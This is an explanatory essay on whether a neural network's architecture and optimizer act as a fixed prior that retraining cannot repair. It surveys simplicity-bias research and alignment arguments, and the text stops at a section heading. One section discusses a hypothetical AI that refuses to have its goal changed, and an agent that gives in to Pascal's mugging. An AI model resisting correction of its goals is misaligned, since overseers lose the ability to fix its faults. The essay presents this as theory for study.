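# Architecture and optimizer biases as a fixed prior beneath neural network retraining

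## Why might a learner be unable to repair its own prior?

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learning system prefer some of the functions that fit its data to others that fit equally well. In a neural network, much of that bias comes from choices engineers make before training begins, namely the network's architecture and the optimizer that adjusts its weights. These choices bear on an older question in AI theory, which is whether a reasoner can find and fix faults in its own starting assumptions. An idealized reasoner that follows the rules of probability may be unable to, because it has to use those assumptions to judge them. A neural network seems better placed because further training can change anything it has learned, but that training may leave the biases from its architecture and optimizer unchanged.

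### What retraining changes

A neural network is a function built out of many simple operations. A toy example shows the parts. Take a network with a single number x as its input, a single output, and three units in between:

f(x) = c + a₁·max(0, w₁x + b₁) + a₂·max(0, w₂x + b₂) + a₃·max(0, w₃x + b₃)

The ten numbers a₁ to a₃, b₁ to b₃, w₁ to w₃ and c are the weights, or parameters, which training changes. The architecture is the rest of the formula, here one layer of three units that each apply max(0, ·). The parameter-function map takes each setting of the weights to the function of x that the network computes with those weights. Several settings can give the same function; for example, swapping the first unit's numbers with the second's doesn't change the output.

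Training starts from an initialization, a random draw of the weights. An optimizer then changes them step by step. The simplest optimizer, gradient descent, works out how the error on the training data would respond to a small change in each weight, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is all the weights, L is the error, ∇L is the slope of the error with respect to each weight, and η is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples at a time. Adam and Muon, two optimizers now used for large models, transform the step before taking it.

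The word "retraining" covers two procedures. Retraining from scratch discards the weights, draws new ones and runs the optimizer again, perhaps on different data. Continued training starts from the weights that earlier training produced. Fine-tuning, the usual way to adapt a finished language model to a new task, is one kind of continued training. Both procedures can change all ten numbers in the toy network, but they can't add a fourth unit. With three units, the graph of f has at most four straight pieces, so retraining can't make this network compute x² exactly, whatever the data.

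Early machine learning research met the same limit in another form. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) pointed out that a program with a fixed language for expressing concepts may be unable to describe a new concept, and therefore unable to learn it. They proposed a program that extends its own language. Gordon and desJardins later treated changing a bias as a search among biases, one level above the search among hypotheses. Large modern networks are seldom unable to represent a concept. They can fit almost any finite set of examples in an enormous number of ways, so what they learn depends on which fit training picks.

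### Why every learner needs a bias

Mitchell (1980), in the classic paper *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, defines bias as any basis for choosing one generalization over another apart from agreement with the training examples. A learner without such a bias cannot generalize beyond those examples. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, define inductive bias in neural networks almost the same way, as the factors other than the data that influence which solutions a network finds.

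A counting example shows why Mitchell was right. Suppose the task is to learn a rule that takes seven yes-or-no inputs and returns yes or no. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations of inputs and therefore 2¹²⁸ possible rules. If the learner sees the correct answer for 100 combinations, 2²⁸ rules, about 268 million, still agree with everything it has seen. For each of the 28 remaining combinations, exactly half of those rules return yes and half return no, so a learner that treats them all alike can only guess.

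The no-free-lunch theorem for supervised learning generalizes the point. As *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) roughly puts it, any two learning algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible input-output pairs and all data distributions. According to *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), how much this matters in practice depends on which problems arise in the real world and how well a learner's bias suits them.

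A bias, then, is an assumption about the world, and it can be a good one. In probability theory the corresponding assumption is the prior. Bayes' rule states how a prior and some data combine:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) · P(H) / P(D)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of a hypothesis H before the data D arrive. P(D | H) is the probability of D if H is true. P(D) is the sum of P(D | H)·P(H) over every hypothesis, and dividing by it makes the results add up to one. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of H given D. If P(H) is zero, the posterior is zero whatever the data.

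### Faults that an improving AI would not correct

An AI that can examine and rewrite itself may start with many faults and correct only some of them as it gets better at everything. *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* (Yudkowsky, 2016), a page on the explanatory website Arbital, sorts the faults by whether the AI itself would count them as faults.

An AI's trouble with general relativity should go away, as should its tendency to lose to humans at poker or crash when shown a picture of a dolphin. A mistaken belief about gravity produces wrong predictions, which interfere with almost any goal, so the AI has a reason to correct the belief.

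A learner with a wrong goal has no such reason to change it. Yudkowsky gives the example of Gandhi, who does not want to kill anyone and is offered a pill that would make him want to. Gandhi refuses because he foresees that he would kill people, which he now thinks would be terrible. An AI that wants only paperclips will refuse to have its goal changed for the same reason. Yudkowsky calls this a reflectively consistent degree of freedom, meaning that an AI might have property X₁ or property X₂, and whichever it has, it wants to keep. More intelligence does not settle which property the AI will have, so somebody has to specify it.

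Yudkowsky extends the idea from an agent's goals (its utility function) to its decision theory and its prior. A decision theory is the rule an agent uses to choose based on its beliefs and goals, and different decision theories seem to be stable under self-modification in different ways. A Bayesian agent that builds a copy of itself wants the copy to have the same prior, or that prior updated by Bayes' rule, so a prior that looks faulty to humans might last. In Pascal's mugging, for example, a stranger demands a small payment and promises an astronomically large good in return. If an agent's prior does not lower the probability of such promises as fast as the promises grow, the agent pays, and by its own calculation it was right to. Yudkowsky says only that priors are consistent under reflection "by default" and that bugs in them "might not" fix themselves.

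The following urn example takes its set-up from Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*. Someone has drawn nine balls, three red and six white, and two agents must say how likely the next is to be red. The first agent believes that the maker of the urn picked a number between 0 and 1 at random and made it the fixed chance of red on every draw. Its answer is 4/11. The second believes that the urn started with ten red balls and ten white, which would leave seven red and four white, so its answer is 7/11. Both agents saw the same balls and did the arithmetic correctly.

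Now let each agent decide whose forecast to rely on from here. Suppose a forecaster that gives red the probability q pays a penalty of (1 − q)² if the ball is red and q² if it is white. An agent that believes the true chance is p expects the forecaster to pay

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

and this is lowest when q equals p. The first agent expects a penalty of 28/121, or about 0.23, from its own forecast and 37/121, or about 0.31, from its rival's. The second agent arrives at the same two figures the other way round. Offered a swap of priors, both decline, and neither is being stubborn.

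More draws may not make them agree either. Suppose the urn started with ten balls of each colour, and ten red and nine white have been drawn. The last ball must be white, and the second agent knows it. The first still gives red a probability of 11/21, because none of its hypotheses allows a colour to run out. An agent that began by giving each story about the urn a probability of one half would have done better. Three reds in the first nine draws have a probability of 0.10 on the first story and 0.15 on the second, so Bayes' rule would have raised its probability for the second story to 0.15/(0.15 + 0.10), or 0.60. Data can correct a prior, but only in favour of possibilities to which the prior gave some weight.

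Yudkowsky's essay also describes a more extreme case, minds that expect an event to become less likely the more often it has happened. They justify keeping a prior that has always failed by saying "Because it's never worked for us before!", since under that prior repeated failure is a reason to expect success.

Benthall (2017) takes a similar view of the prior in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, which argues that fears of a runaway self-improving AI are misplaced. In Benthall's account, a predicting agent can compute Bayes' rule more accurately, even perfectly, and faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It can also gather better data, but it needs the outside world for that. It cannot improve its prior by modifying itself, because the prior is by definition whatever bias the agent did not learn from data. The agent could change its prior, but would have no intelligent basis for doing so.

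It is almost true by definition that a learner cannot repair its own prior. Anything an agent discovers about its assumptions from evidence counts as learning, and "prior" refers to whatever is left. This definition is useful for neural networks because Bencomo and colleagues define inductive bias similarly, as whatever influences the result other than the data.

People seem to be an exception to this. In 2010 the computer engineer Wei Dai observed in *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* that humans went from having no concept of probability to Bayesian updating, then to a "universal" prior that covers every computer program, and then to the suspicion that this prior is wrong or incomplete. A machine that maximized expected utility with the universal prior built in could never have taken the last step. Dai offered three guesses about why humans can, without choosing among them. It may be that nearly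 all minds can do philosophy and such maximizers are rare exceptions, that evolution produced the ability as a by-product of something else, or that it was luck. If the first guess is right, the problem affects an idealized machine but few real minds. A trained network is at least like a person in that nobody wrote its prior into it as a formula.

### Deferring to people

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed in a comment on Yudkowsky's page that reflective degrees of freedom will not fix themselves, and described two ways to get them right. Designers can work out the correct settings and build a system that has them, or they can build a system that defers to human judgement, including the judgements people would reach if they thought for longer. A deferring system starts with a prior but treats it as interim. Its goal is to adopt whatever prior humans would endorse on reflection,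 so it has no reason to protect its current one. Christiano thought deference was much more promising, partly because designers will need techniques for making an AI defer about values anyway, and the same techniques should work for priors.

In the fuller thread under Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, an unsigned reply, evidently Yudkowsky's, argues that deference moves the problem into whatever part of the system models the humans. Suppose a builder who has never heard of Pascal's mugging gives an AI a prior over computer programs and a utility function that adds up everyone's welfare, since both seem to approximate how people think. The AI behaves well in training but gives in to a mugger once it is powerful. A system that learns to predict human judgements could fail in the same way, because the most compact summary of what people approved might be close to "maximize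 total welfare", which would break down at the same edge case. Christiano answered that the proposal did not assume superintelligence and looked just as good for existing machine learning systems. In *Indirect decision theory*, a separate Arbital essay, he was also not yet convinced that people cannot delegate decision theory to an AI.

Wei Dai argued in *The Long (Self-)Correction* (July 2026) that humans are themselves unsafe and cannot safely oversee powerful AI or serve as the target for its values. If he is right, an AI that defers to humans could inherit their faults along with their judgement.

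The rejoinder is easier to assess for neural networks, because Christiano later worked through a version of it. Christiano's *Learning the prior* (2020) starts with someone who has a set of past questions with known answers and wants to predict the answers to a different set, such as questions about the coming years. The usual method is to fit a network to the old questions and run it on the new ones. Christiano wrote that this method relies on "a somewhat strange prior" that depends on exactly how one optimizes the network. It may favour the network with the smallest weights, the one SGD finds most easily, or the one that performs best when training switches off units at random. None of these priors is close to what a thoughtful person would believe after studying the old answers. Christiano therefore proposed that people draw the lessons from the old data and answer a sample of the new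 questions themselves. The network would only have to extend their answers to more questions from the same pool.

A commenter, ESRogs, asked whether the same problem returns, since a network with a strange prior is now predicting the humans' answers. Christiano replied that networks do well when training and test questions come from the same pool, and that the strangeness shows when the two differ. This does narrow the problem, but another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, pointed out a remaining gap. Consider a network that is trained on N human answers, then asked 10N questions, and that gives a catastrophic answer with probability 1/(10N) each time. It would get through training without a catastrophic answer about nine times in ten, but would probably give at least one afterwards. Christiano accepted that the method guarantees quality only on average and that rare failures need a further solution.

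A third commenter, wangscarpet, suggested imagining two architectures trained on the same human answers. They would almost surely disagree somewhere, and since the data were identical, the disagreement would have to come from the architectures.

### The argument about networks

That remark leads to the argument that a neural network might have a prior beyond the reach of its own reflection, where "reflection" means a system's examination and revision of its own ways of reasoning. In steps, it goes like this:

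1. Reflection uses the prior that it examines.
2. In a neural network, retraining can change any weight, and so any belief or habit of reasoning that the network has learned.
3. Retraining still needs a bias to choose among the functions that fit the data.
4. The architecture and the optimizer supply that bias.
5. So the fixed component, meaning a part of the reasoner that its own reflection would leave as it is even if it is faulty, may lie in the architecture and the optimizer.

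No author seems to have made this whole argument. It combines an argument about ideal agents from Yudkowsky and Benthall with results about networks from people who were mostly studying other questions. Christiano's remark about strange priors comes closest to connecting the two.

The argument is easiest to attack where it moves from ideal Bayesian agents to neural networks. An ideal Bayesian agent has one prior, which it both starts from and reasons with. A network has two things that might be called a prior. One is its explicit prior, the assumptions a trained system uses in its own reasoning, for instance when a language model judges which of two explanations is more likely. This prior is a product of the weights, so retraining can change it. The other is the bias of the process that set the weights, which may never appear in the system's reasoning. Yudkowsky's agents keep their priors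 because they consult them and approve. A network does not consult its optimizer when it reflects, so if the optimizer's bias lasts, it must last for a different reason. The bias may shape the standards by which the network judges, or the network may never detect it.

A mind can find faults in itself even though it must use its own reasoning to look for them. *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* gives the example of people who lose their religion. While still believers, they notice that their prayers go unanswered, and they begin to doubt by standards they already hold, without first stepping into a neutral state to assess their faith. A reasoner stays stuck only if its faulty assumption also determines how it interprets the evidence against that assumption, as the first agent's does with the urn.

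Counting is enough to show that a learner needs some bias, but not how strong that bias is. How much the learner relies on it depends on the data. In the example with seven inputs, a learner that has seen 100 of the 128 answers depends on its bias for the other 28, and one that has seen all 128 does not depend on it at all. A network's bias should therefore matter most for questions where no one can supply training answers.

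Experiments are needed to determine whether the bias comes from the architecture and the optimizer. Networks with random weights already favour some functions over others before any training, which is evidence that the architecture contributes. The initialization may contribute too. Retraining from scratch draws new initial weights but normally keeps the distribution they are drawn from. Continued training keeps even more, because it starts from weights shaped by all the earlier data.

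The conclusion has to be qualified with "may", because a bias that lasts through every round of retraining might still be harmless, or even correct. "Fixed under retraining" is also a weaker property than "fixed under reflection", because a system that understood its own construction could ask for a different architecture. Engineers can already change a network's architecture after training, despite the common assumption that it must stay the same. *Network of Theseus (Like the ship)* describes a method that replaces a trained network's components a few at a time until its architecture is entirely different, while preserving the original's performance. But changing the architecture may not remove the bias. If the converted network gives the same answers as the original, it may also have inherited the original's bias toward some functions over others, which would now be in its weights.

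## Does an untrained network already favour some functions?

A network computes some function before it has seen any data, because initialization gives every weight a value. Researchers can therefore measure a network's bias before training by drawing the weights at random many times and recording which function each draw produces. In ordinary networks, simple functions come up far more often than complicated ones. The size of this difference depends on the network's design, especially the non-linear function that its units apply.

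### A prior made of random weights

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, proposed that the parameter-function map explains much of why networks generalize. If f_θ is the function that the map assigns to the weights θ, the prior over functions is the probability that randomly drawn weights compute a given function f:

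P(f) = ∫ 1[f_θ = f] p(θ) dθ

Here p(θ) is the probability density of the initialization, and 1[f_θ = f] equals 1 if the weights θ compute f and 0 if they don't. The integral adds up p(θ) over the region of weight space that computes f, so P(f) is the probability that a random initialization lands in that region. P(f) depends on the architecture and the distribution of the initial weights, but not on the data or the optimizer.

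A network with two weights is small enough to work out by hand. It takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and outputs yes if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than zero. Suppose the initialization draws w₁ and w₂ independently from the same distribution, which is symmetric around zero.

| Weights | Rule the network computes | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both negative | Always no | 1/4 |
| Both positive | Yes if either input is 1 | 1/4 |
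| w₁ positive, w₂ negative, w₁ larger in size | Yes if x₁ is 1 | 1/8 |
| w₁ positive, w₂ negative, w₂ larger in size | Yes only if x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0 | 1/8 |
| w₂ positive, w₁ negative, w₂ larger in size | Yes if x₂ is 1 | 1/8 |
| w₂ positive, w₁ negative, w₁ larger in size | Yes only if x₂ is 1 and x₁ is 0 | 1/8 |

Two yes-or-no inputs allow 16 rules, and a learner with no preference would give each a probability of 1/16. This network gives two rules a probability of 1/4 each, four rules 1/8 each, and the other ten zero.

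In *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) studied the same kind of network, called a perceptron, with n inputs. They proved that the number of input combinations that get a yes is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. Their proof fixes the sizes of the weights and varies their signs. Each of the 2ⁿ ways to choose the signs gives a different number of yeses, as the table shows for n = 2.

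With seven inputs, the rule that always answers no has a probability of 1/128. The seven rules that answer yes to exactly one combination have a total probability of 1/128, and so do the far more numerous rules that answer yes to half of the combinations. On average, rules with more lopsided answers are therefore more likely. Mingard and colleagues also proved that this bias grows with the number of layers of ReLU units, which apply the function max(0, ·), at least when the layers are very wide.

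### Why common functions should be simple

Valle Pérez and colleagues expected a more general pattern, in which the probability of a function has a ceiling that falls exponentially with its complexity:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

K(f) approximates the Kolmogorov complexity of f, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints all of f's outputs. The constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. Dingle, Camargo and Louis had derived the bound for input-output maps in general and found that it fits examples as different as RNA folding and a formula for pricing financial options.

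The idea behind the bound is that a probable output has a short description. Suppose a map with a short description turns random settings into outputs. We can then identify an output f by describing the map and giving f's place in a list of the outputs, sorted from most to least probable. If f has probability P(f), its place is at most 1/P(f), because otherwise the probabilities of f and the outputs above it would add up to more than one. Writing down its place takes at most about log₂(1/P(f)) bits, so K(f) is at most about log₂(1/P(f)) plus a constant for describing the map. Rearranging this gives the bound with a = 1.

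Valle Pérez and colleagues listed five conditions for applying the simplicity-bias bound to a map from settings to outputs. First, the map must have a short description compared with its typical outputs. Second, it must have many more settings than outputs, because otherwise the outputs' probabilities could not differ much. Third, it must have many possible outputs. Fourth, it must be non-linear. The fifth condition, which the group called perhaps the least understood, is that the map must not mostly produce strings like the digits of π, which a short program can generate but which look random to any practical compression program. A network easily meets the first condition once it has many inputs, because its architecture takes few bits to describe, while a typical function of n yes-or-no inputs takes about 2ⁿ.

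Even when all five conditions hold, the bound does not show that a map is biased. A learner could have 128 weights, one for each combination of seven binary inputs, and answer yes whenever the weight for that combination is positive. Random weights make all 2¹²⁸ functions equally likely, so this learner has no bias, but it still satisfies the bound because no function's probability exceeds its upper limit.

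Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledged this limit, and Mingard and colleagues stressed it. The bound implies that if a network is biased, the bias is towards simplicity, but it doesn't explain why networks are biased. The theorem about perceptrons proves, independently of the bound, that a bias exists in one small case. Mingard and colleagues added that the bound has been rigorously proved only for true Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute, and only when that complexity is large, so researchers have to measure P(f) for real networks.

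### Counting functions among 2¹²⁸

Valle Pérez and colleagues built a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. They checked that it could compute almost all of the 2¹²⁸ possible functions, then sampled its weights at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared.

The frequencies followed Zipf's law, in which the second most common item is half as common as the first, the third a third as common, and so on. For 2¹²⁸ functions the law gives the function in place r a probability of

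P(r) = 1/(r · ln 2¹²⁸)

and this fitted the measurements without any adjustment. Since ln 2¹²⁸ is about 89, the most common function should turn up about once in 89 draws, and the rarest should be 2¹²⁸ times less likely. That is the source of the group's estimate that P(f) spans 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation. Ten billion draws can't reveal probabilities much below one in ten billion, so the experiment itself covers about eight orders of magnitude and the formula supplies the rest. Drawing the weights from a different distribution, or with a different spread, hardly changed the curve.

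To test whether the common functions were also simple, the group wrote each function as a string of 128 zeros and ones, its answers to the 128 combinations in numerical order. They measured each string's complexity with a method based on the Lempel-Ziv compression algorithm, which cuts a string into pieces that have not occurred before, so a repetitive string needs few pieces. Every function with a high probability had a low Lempel-Ziv complexity.

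Lempel-Ziv complexity is only a proxy. It rates the digits of π as complex, although a short program can generate them, and listing the inputs in another order changes the string without changing the function. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore tried other measures, including the length of the shortest logical formula for a function and the share of small input changes that alter its output. All of them correlated with probability, though they differed in which regularities they could detect. To check that the networks weren't merely favouring lopsided answers, the group also trained them on target functions that answer yes to exactly half the combinations. The networks still did better on the more compressible targets. They also did better than guessing on some targets with the highest possible Lempel-Ziv score, so the bias seems to extend to regularities that the measure misses.

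A harder objection is that simplicity depends on the language of description. A function that takes one line in one programming language may take twenty in another. Switching languages changes K(f) by at most the length of a program that translates between them, which hardly matters for very long descriptions. But any of these functions can be written out in full in 128 bits, and a translator can easily be longer than that. For a network this small, "simple" can only mean simple by the measures people have tried. The agreement among those measures is good evidence of a real pattern, but two architectures could both favour simple functions and still generalise differently from the same data.

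### A strong bias can still be too weak

The number of functions with complexity K grows as 2^K, so a network can be much more likely to produce any given simple function than any given complex one and still produce a complex one nearly every time. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (*Nature Communications*, 2025), Mingard, Rees, Valle-Pérez and Louis tested this by varying the strength of the bias toward simple functions. Earlier researchers had mostly been unable to change it much, so they could not rule out that some other property of the networks made them generalize well.

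The team varied the spread of the initial weights in a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and ten layers of 40 units. Each unit applied tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. They drew the weights from a bell curve centred on zero and raised its standard deviation in steps from 1 to 8. With small weights, tanh is nearly a straight line, and similar inputs stay similar from layer to layer. With large weights, it acts almost like a switch, and small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until the output looks erratic. Changing the spread has little effect on ReLU networks. For any positive c, max(0, cx) equals c·max(0, x), so scaling up all the weights makes the output larger without changing its sign.

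At scale 1, P(f) falls roughly as 2^(−K). Since there are about 2^K functions of complexity K, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. At scale 8, the simplest functions are still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but complex functions are so much more numerous that random weights nearly always produce one.

The team then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations until they made no mistakes, and tested them on the other 64. About 18 billion billion (2⁶⁴) functions agree with all the training answers. A learner that treats them all alike can only guess at the unseen answers. A Bayesian learner rules out every function that gets a training answer wrong and leaves the relative odds of the rest unchanged, so its conclusions about the 64 unseen combinations depend on its prior.

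An idealized example shows how much a weaker prior can hurt. Suppose the true rule has a complexity of 30 bits, and about 2⁶⁴ functions with a complexity of 128 bits also fit the training answers by luck.

- If P(f) is proportional to 2^(−K), the true rule has a weight of 2^(−30). The complex functions together have 2⁶⁴ × 2^(−128), or 2^(−64), so the true rule is favoured by about 17 billion to one.
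- If P(f) is proportional to 2^(−K/2), the true rule has a weight of 2^(−15). The complex functions together have 2⁶⁴ × 2^(−64), or 1, and now the odds are about 33,000 to one against the true rule.

With the weaker prior, the true rule is still more than 500 trillion times as likely as any one of the complex alternatives, but there are so many of them that together they are more likely than the true rule.

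The networks behaved in much the same way after training. On simple targets, the network with scale 1 made far fewer errors than the one with scale 8. The function the scale-1 network learned most often was typically simpler than the target, while the scale-8 network usually learned functions more complex than the target. Both did badly on very complex targets. In one comparison with 100 training combinations, all 10,000 functions sampled from the scale-1 network had a Lempel-Ziv complexity of about 70 or less, and all 10,000 from the scale-8 network had a complexity of about 70 or more. The two networks had the same layers, units and training data. Retraining them from scratch would not remove the difference, because each network's new starting weights would come from the same distribution as before.

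The team also predicted the complexity of the functions a network would learn by multiplying the prior probability of each level of complexity by a term for how well functions of that complexity fit the data. The predictions closely matched the trained networks. This method works only if SGD finds functions in roughly the proportions that P(f) implies, and other researchers dispute that it does.

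In the published *Peer Review File*, one referee objected to the size of the network, calling the set-up "extremely unrealistic" and suggesting a title that would confine the claim to networks of ten layers and 40 units with seven Boolean inputs. The team replied that larger networks and a calculation for infinitely wide ones gave similar results, that physicists learn about magnets from equally simplified models, and that 2¹²⁸ functions are plenty to overfit with. The referee did not change their mind, but two others recommended publication.

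The reply deals well with the number of units but less well with the number of inputs, because counting functions one by one is feasible only when there are very few inputs. For anything larger, the team had to rely on rougher evidence. They trained wider networks on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, and larger initial weights and more layers again led to more errors on new images. For the digits, they also estimated complexity from how densely a network's decision boundaries are packed, and found that larger initial weights shifted random networks towards complex functions. When they replaced a quarter or half of the digits' labels with wrong ones, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the more strongly biased network shrank. These findings fit the Boolean results, but they don't measure P(f).

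### What sets the preferred complexity

The Boolean studies come from overlapping groups at Oxford. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result with a different method, but concluded that a network's architecture gives it a preferred level of complexity, which is not necessarily low.

They gave random weights to networks with two inputs, computed the output at every point of a grid, and treated the result as a greyscale image. Simple functions look like smooth shading, and complex ones look like static. They measured complexity by the frequencies of the waves that add up to the image, the order of the polynomials that add up to it, and how well the image compresses. The three measures agreed closely.

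Nearly every untrained ReLU network sampled computed a simple function, whatever its depth or weight size. With tanh, sine or bell-shaped activation functions, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, lowered complexity, while multiplying signals together, as attention layers do, raised it. Layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard mean and spread, removed the effect of weight size. Adding units to a layer did not affect complexity. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, combine parts that raise complexity with parts that lower it.

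Teney and colleagues also built a network that favours no frequency. Its weights set the strengths of waves of every frequency in a fixed range, so random weights produce something like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network, but the trained network is useless in practice because nothing steers it towards one way of filling the gaps between training examples. A flexible network can therefore fit its data without generalizing.

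A bias towards simplicity can also be wrong for the task. In one experiment, researchers trained networks to classify lists of whole numbers from 0 to 15 by whether the sum, after division by M, left a remainder of at most M/2. The smaller M is, the more often the correct answer switches as the sum grows. ReLU networks learned the training examples perfectly for M = 10, 7 and 4, but generalised well only for M = 10. Some networks with other activation functions succeeded for all three values, provided that the researchers multiplied the input to the activation function by a suitable constant, which had to be larger for smaller M. Other activation functions failed whatever the constant, so matching the level of complexity to the task is not enough.

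The same constant could also determine which of two features a network relied on. Teney and colleagues trained networks on images of digits beside a coloured band, with labels that matched both the digit and the intensity of the colour. Networks with a small constant, and so a preference for simple functions, relied mostly on the colour. Networks with a medium constant made the most use of the digit. The training data did not favour either feature, so the difference came from the network's bias. This case matters most for the argument about fixed components, because more data of the same kind would not have favoured either feature.

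In these experiments the constant is part of the architecture and stays fixed during training, although it acts much like a change in the scale of the weights. Teney and colleagues also tested whether the starting weights alone explained the effect. They took an architecture that favours simple functions and started gradient descent from weights that computed a complex one, but the trained network did not compute a complex function. They concluded that the architecture shapes both the untrained network and what it later learns.

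Their evidence on language models is thinner. They gave GPT-2, a transformer that OpenAI released in 2019, random weights and had it generate 100 tokens (units of text). They repeated this 1,000 times, and the sequences were relatively easy to compress. Replacing the model's usual activation function with ReLU made the sequences simpler still, while tanh or sine made them more complex. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) later tuned a transformer's non-linear functions to individual tasks.

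### Transformers and single changes to the input

For transformers, researchers have described more specifically which functions random weights favour, using sensitivity, a measure that avoids some of the difficulties with description languages. A function's sensitivity at a string of zeros and ones is the number of positions where changing the digit changes the answer. PARITY, which is true when a string contains an even number of ones, has the highest possible sensitivity because changing any digit reverses the answer. MAJORITY is true when there are more ones than zeros, so a single change matters only when the count is nearly tied. FIRST, which outputs the first digit, has a sensitivity of 1 at every string.

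*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) compares random transformers with random LSTMs, an older architecture that reads a sequence one symbol at a time. With uniformly drawn weights, the transformers were heavily skewed towards low sensitivity and the LSTMs much less so. With the usual initializations, both had low sensitivity and the difference was smaller.

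Two years later Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, offered an explanation. Some settings of the weights make a transformer compute a highly sensitive function, but these settings are isolated. Hahn and Rofin proved that, for long inputs, tiny changes to such weights tend to produce a very different and much less sensitive function. Recurrent networks such as LSTMs don't have this difficulty, which suggests the transformer architecture is responsible.

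Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, have since turned this into a theorem about random weights. Attention averages information over all positions in the input, so each digit in a string of N digits has an influence of about 1/N on the final answer. Layer normalization can magnify such a small difference because it divides by the spread of the signals, which may be close to zero, but random weights rarely make the spread small enough. Kövér and colleagues proved that, with probability one, a random transformer has some strings of sensitivity zero at every sufficiently large length. PARITY and FIRST have no such strings, so the weights that compute either of them at all lengths have probability zero. MAJORITY has an enormous number of these strings, so the theorem doesn't exclude it.

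In practice, engineers add a small constant to the divisor in layer normalization to prevent division by zero. This limits how much layer normalization can magnify its input, which makes the result more restrictive. If a transformer must separate yes from no by a fixed margin, then for long enough strings it can compute only the two constant functions, always yes or always no.

Random transformers are biased towards low sensitivity, which is less common among functions in general. Kövér and colleagues checked this by comparing them with a function that assigns every string a random answer. Any given string then has sensitivity zero with probability 2^(−N), and there are 2^N strings, so on average there is one insensitive string, and the chance of at least one is about 63%. A random transformer is certain to have insensitive strings once N is large, and the theorem guarantees a number that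 grows as a power of N.

"Sufficiently large" is imprecise, though. The guaranteed number is N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5), where L is the number of layers and D is how many numbers represent each position. For the smallest GPT-2, with D = 768 and L = 12, this is about N²⁷. That exceeds the total number of strings until N passes 200, so the guarantee can't hold for shorter strings. The theorem also covers only transformers that answer in a single pass, not models that write out a running count before answering.

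Experiments at moderate lengths show the same tendency. Kövér and colleagues sampled random transformers under four kinds of initialization, and sensitivities clustered near zero more strongly than the theorem requires. The skew persisted after training, and transformers learned MAJORITY reliably but failed on PARITY. The bias can do harm when the input data contain errors. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) reports that transformers trained on noisy data from a specially constructed "trap" function could get stuck on a wrong answer because of their bias towards simple functions.

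Transformers also learned FIRST reliably at these lengths, although the theorem gives it a probability of zero in the limit of long strings. A Bayesian learner could never learn a function with a prior of zero. A transformer, however, handles only strings of limited length, for which the weights that compute FIRST may fill a region of ordinary size. Gradient descent may also find regions of weight space that random draws would almost never hit.

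## Does the bias come from the architecture or from gradient descent?

Random weights are more likely to produce simple functions than complex ones, but engineers train large networks with gradient descent, which may reach functions that random draws almost never produce. Researchers have compared trained networks with random ones that fit the same data. If the two generalize alike, the bias comes from the architecture and the distribution of the initial weights, and switching to another optimizer would hardly change it. If they differ, the optimizer adds its own bias, and engineers could change part of the learner's prior without changing its architecture.

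### Two probabilities to compare

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, defined the two quantities that matter here. One is the Bayesian posterior, the chance that random weights compute the function f once we know that they fit the training set S:

P_B(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

This holds for every f that fits S, and P(S) is the total prior probability of all such functions. The other quantity, P_OPT(f | S), is the probability that an optimizer reaches f when it starts from random weights and stops once the network makes no errors on S.

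The two-weight network from the previous section shows how the architecture's bias and gradient descent's bias can differ. The network outputs yes if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than zero. Suppose the only training example has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and the right answer is yes. The network fits this example whenever w₁ is positive, which happens in half of all random draws. Gradient descent changes only w₁, because w₂ is multiplied by zero and has no effect on the error. Training stops at once if w₁ starts out positive. Otherwise, small steps raise w₁ until it is just above zero, leaving it smaller in magnitude than w₂. If training instead continues with an error measure that keeps falling as the output becomes more confident, w₁ keeps growing and ends up larger in magnitude than w₂.

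| Rule the network computes | Random weights that fit | Gradient descent, stopped at the first fit | Gradient descent, continued for a long time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes if either input is 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Yes if x₁ is 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Yes only if x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 0 |

All three columns use the same architecture, data and distribution of starting weights, so their differences come from the optimizer and from when it stops.

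### A million trained networks

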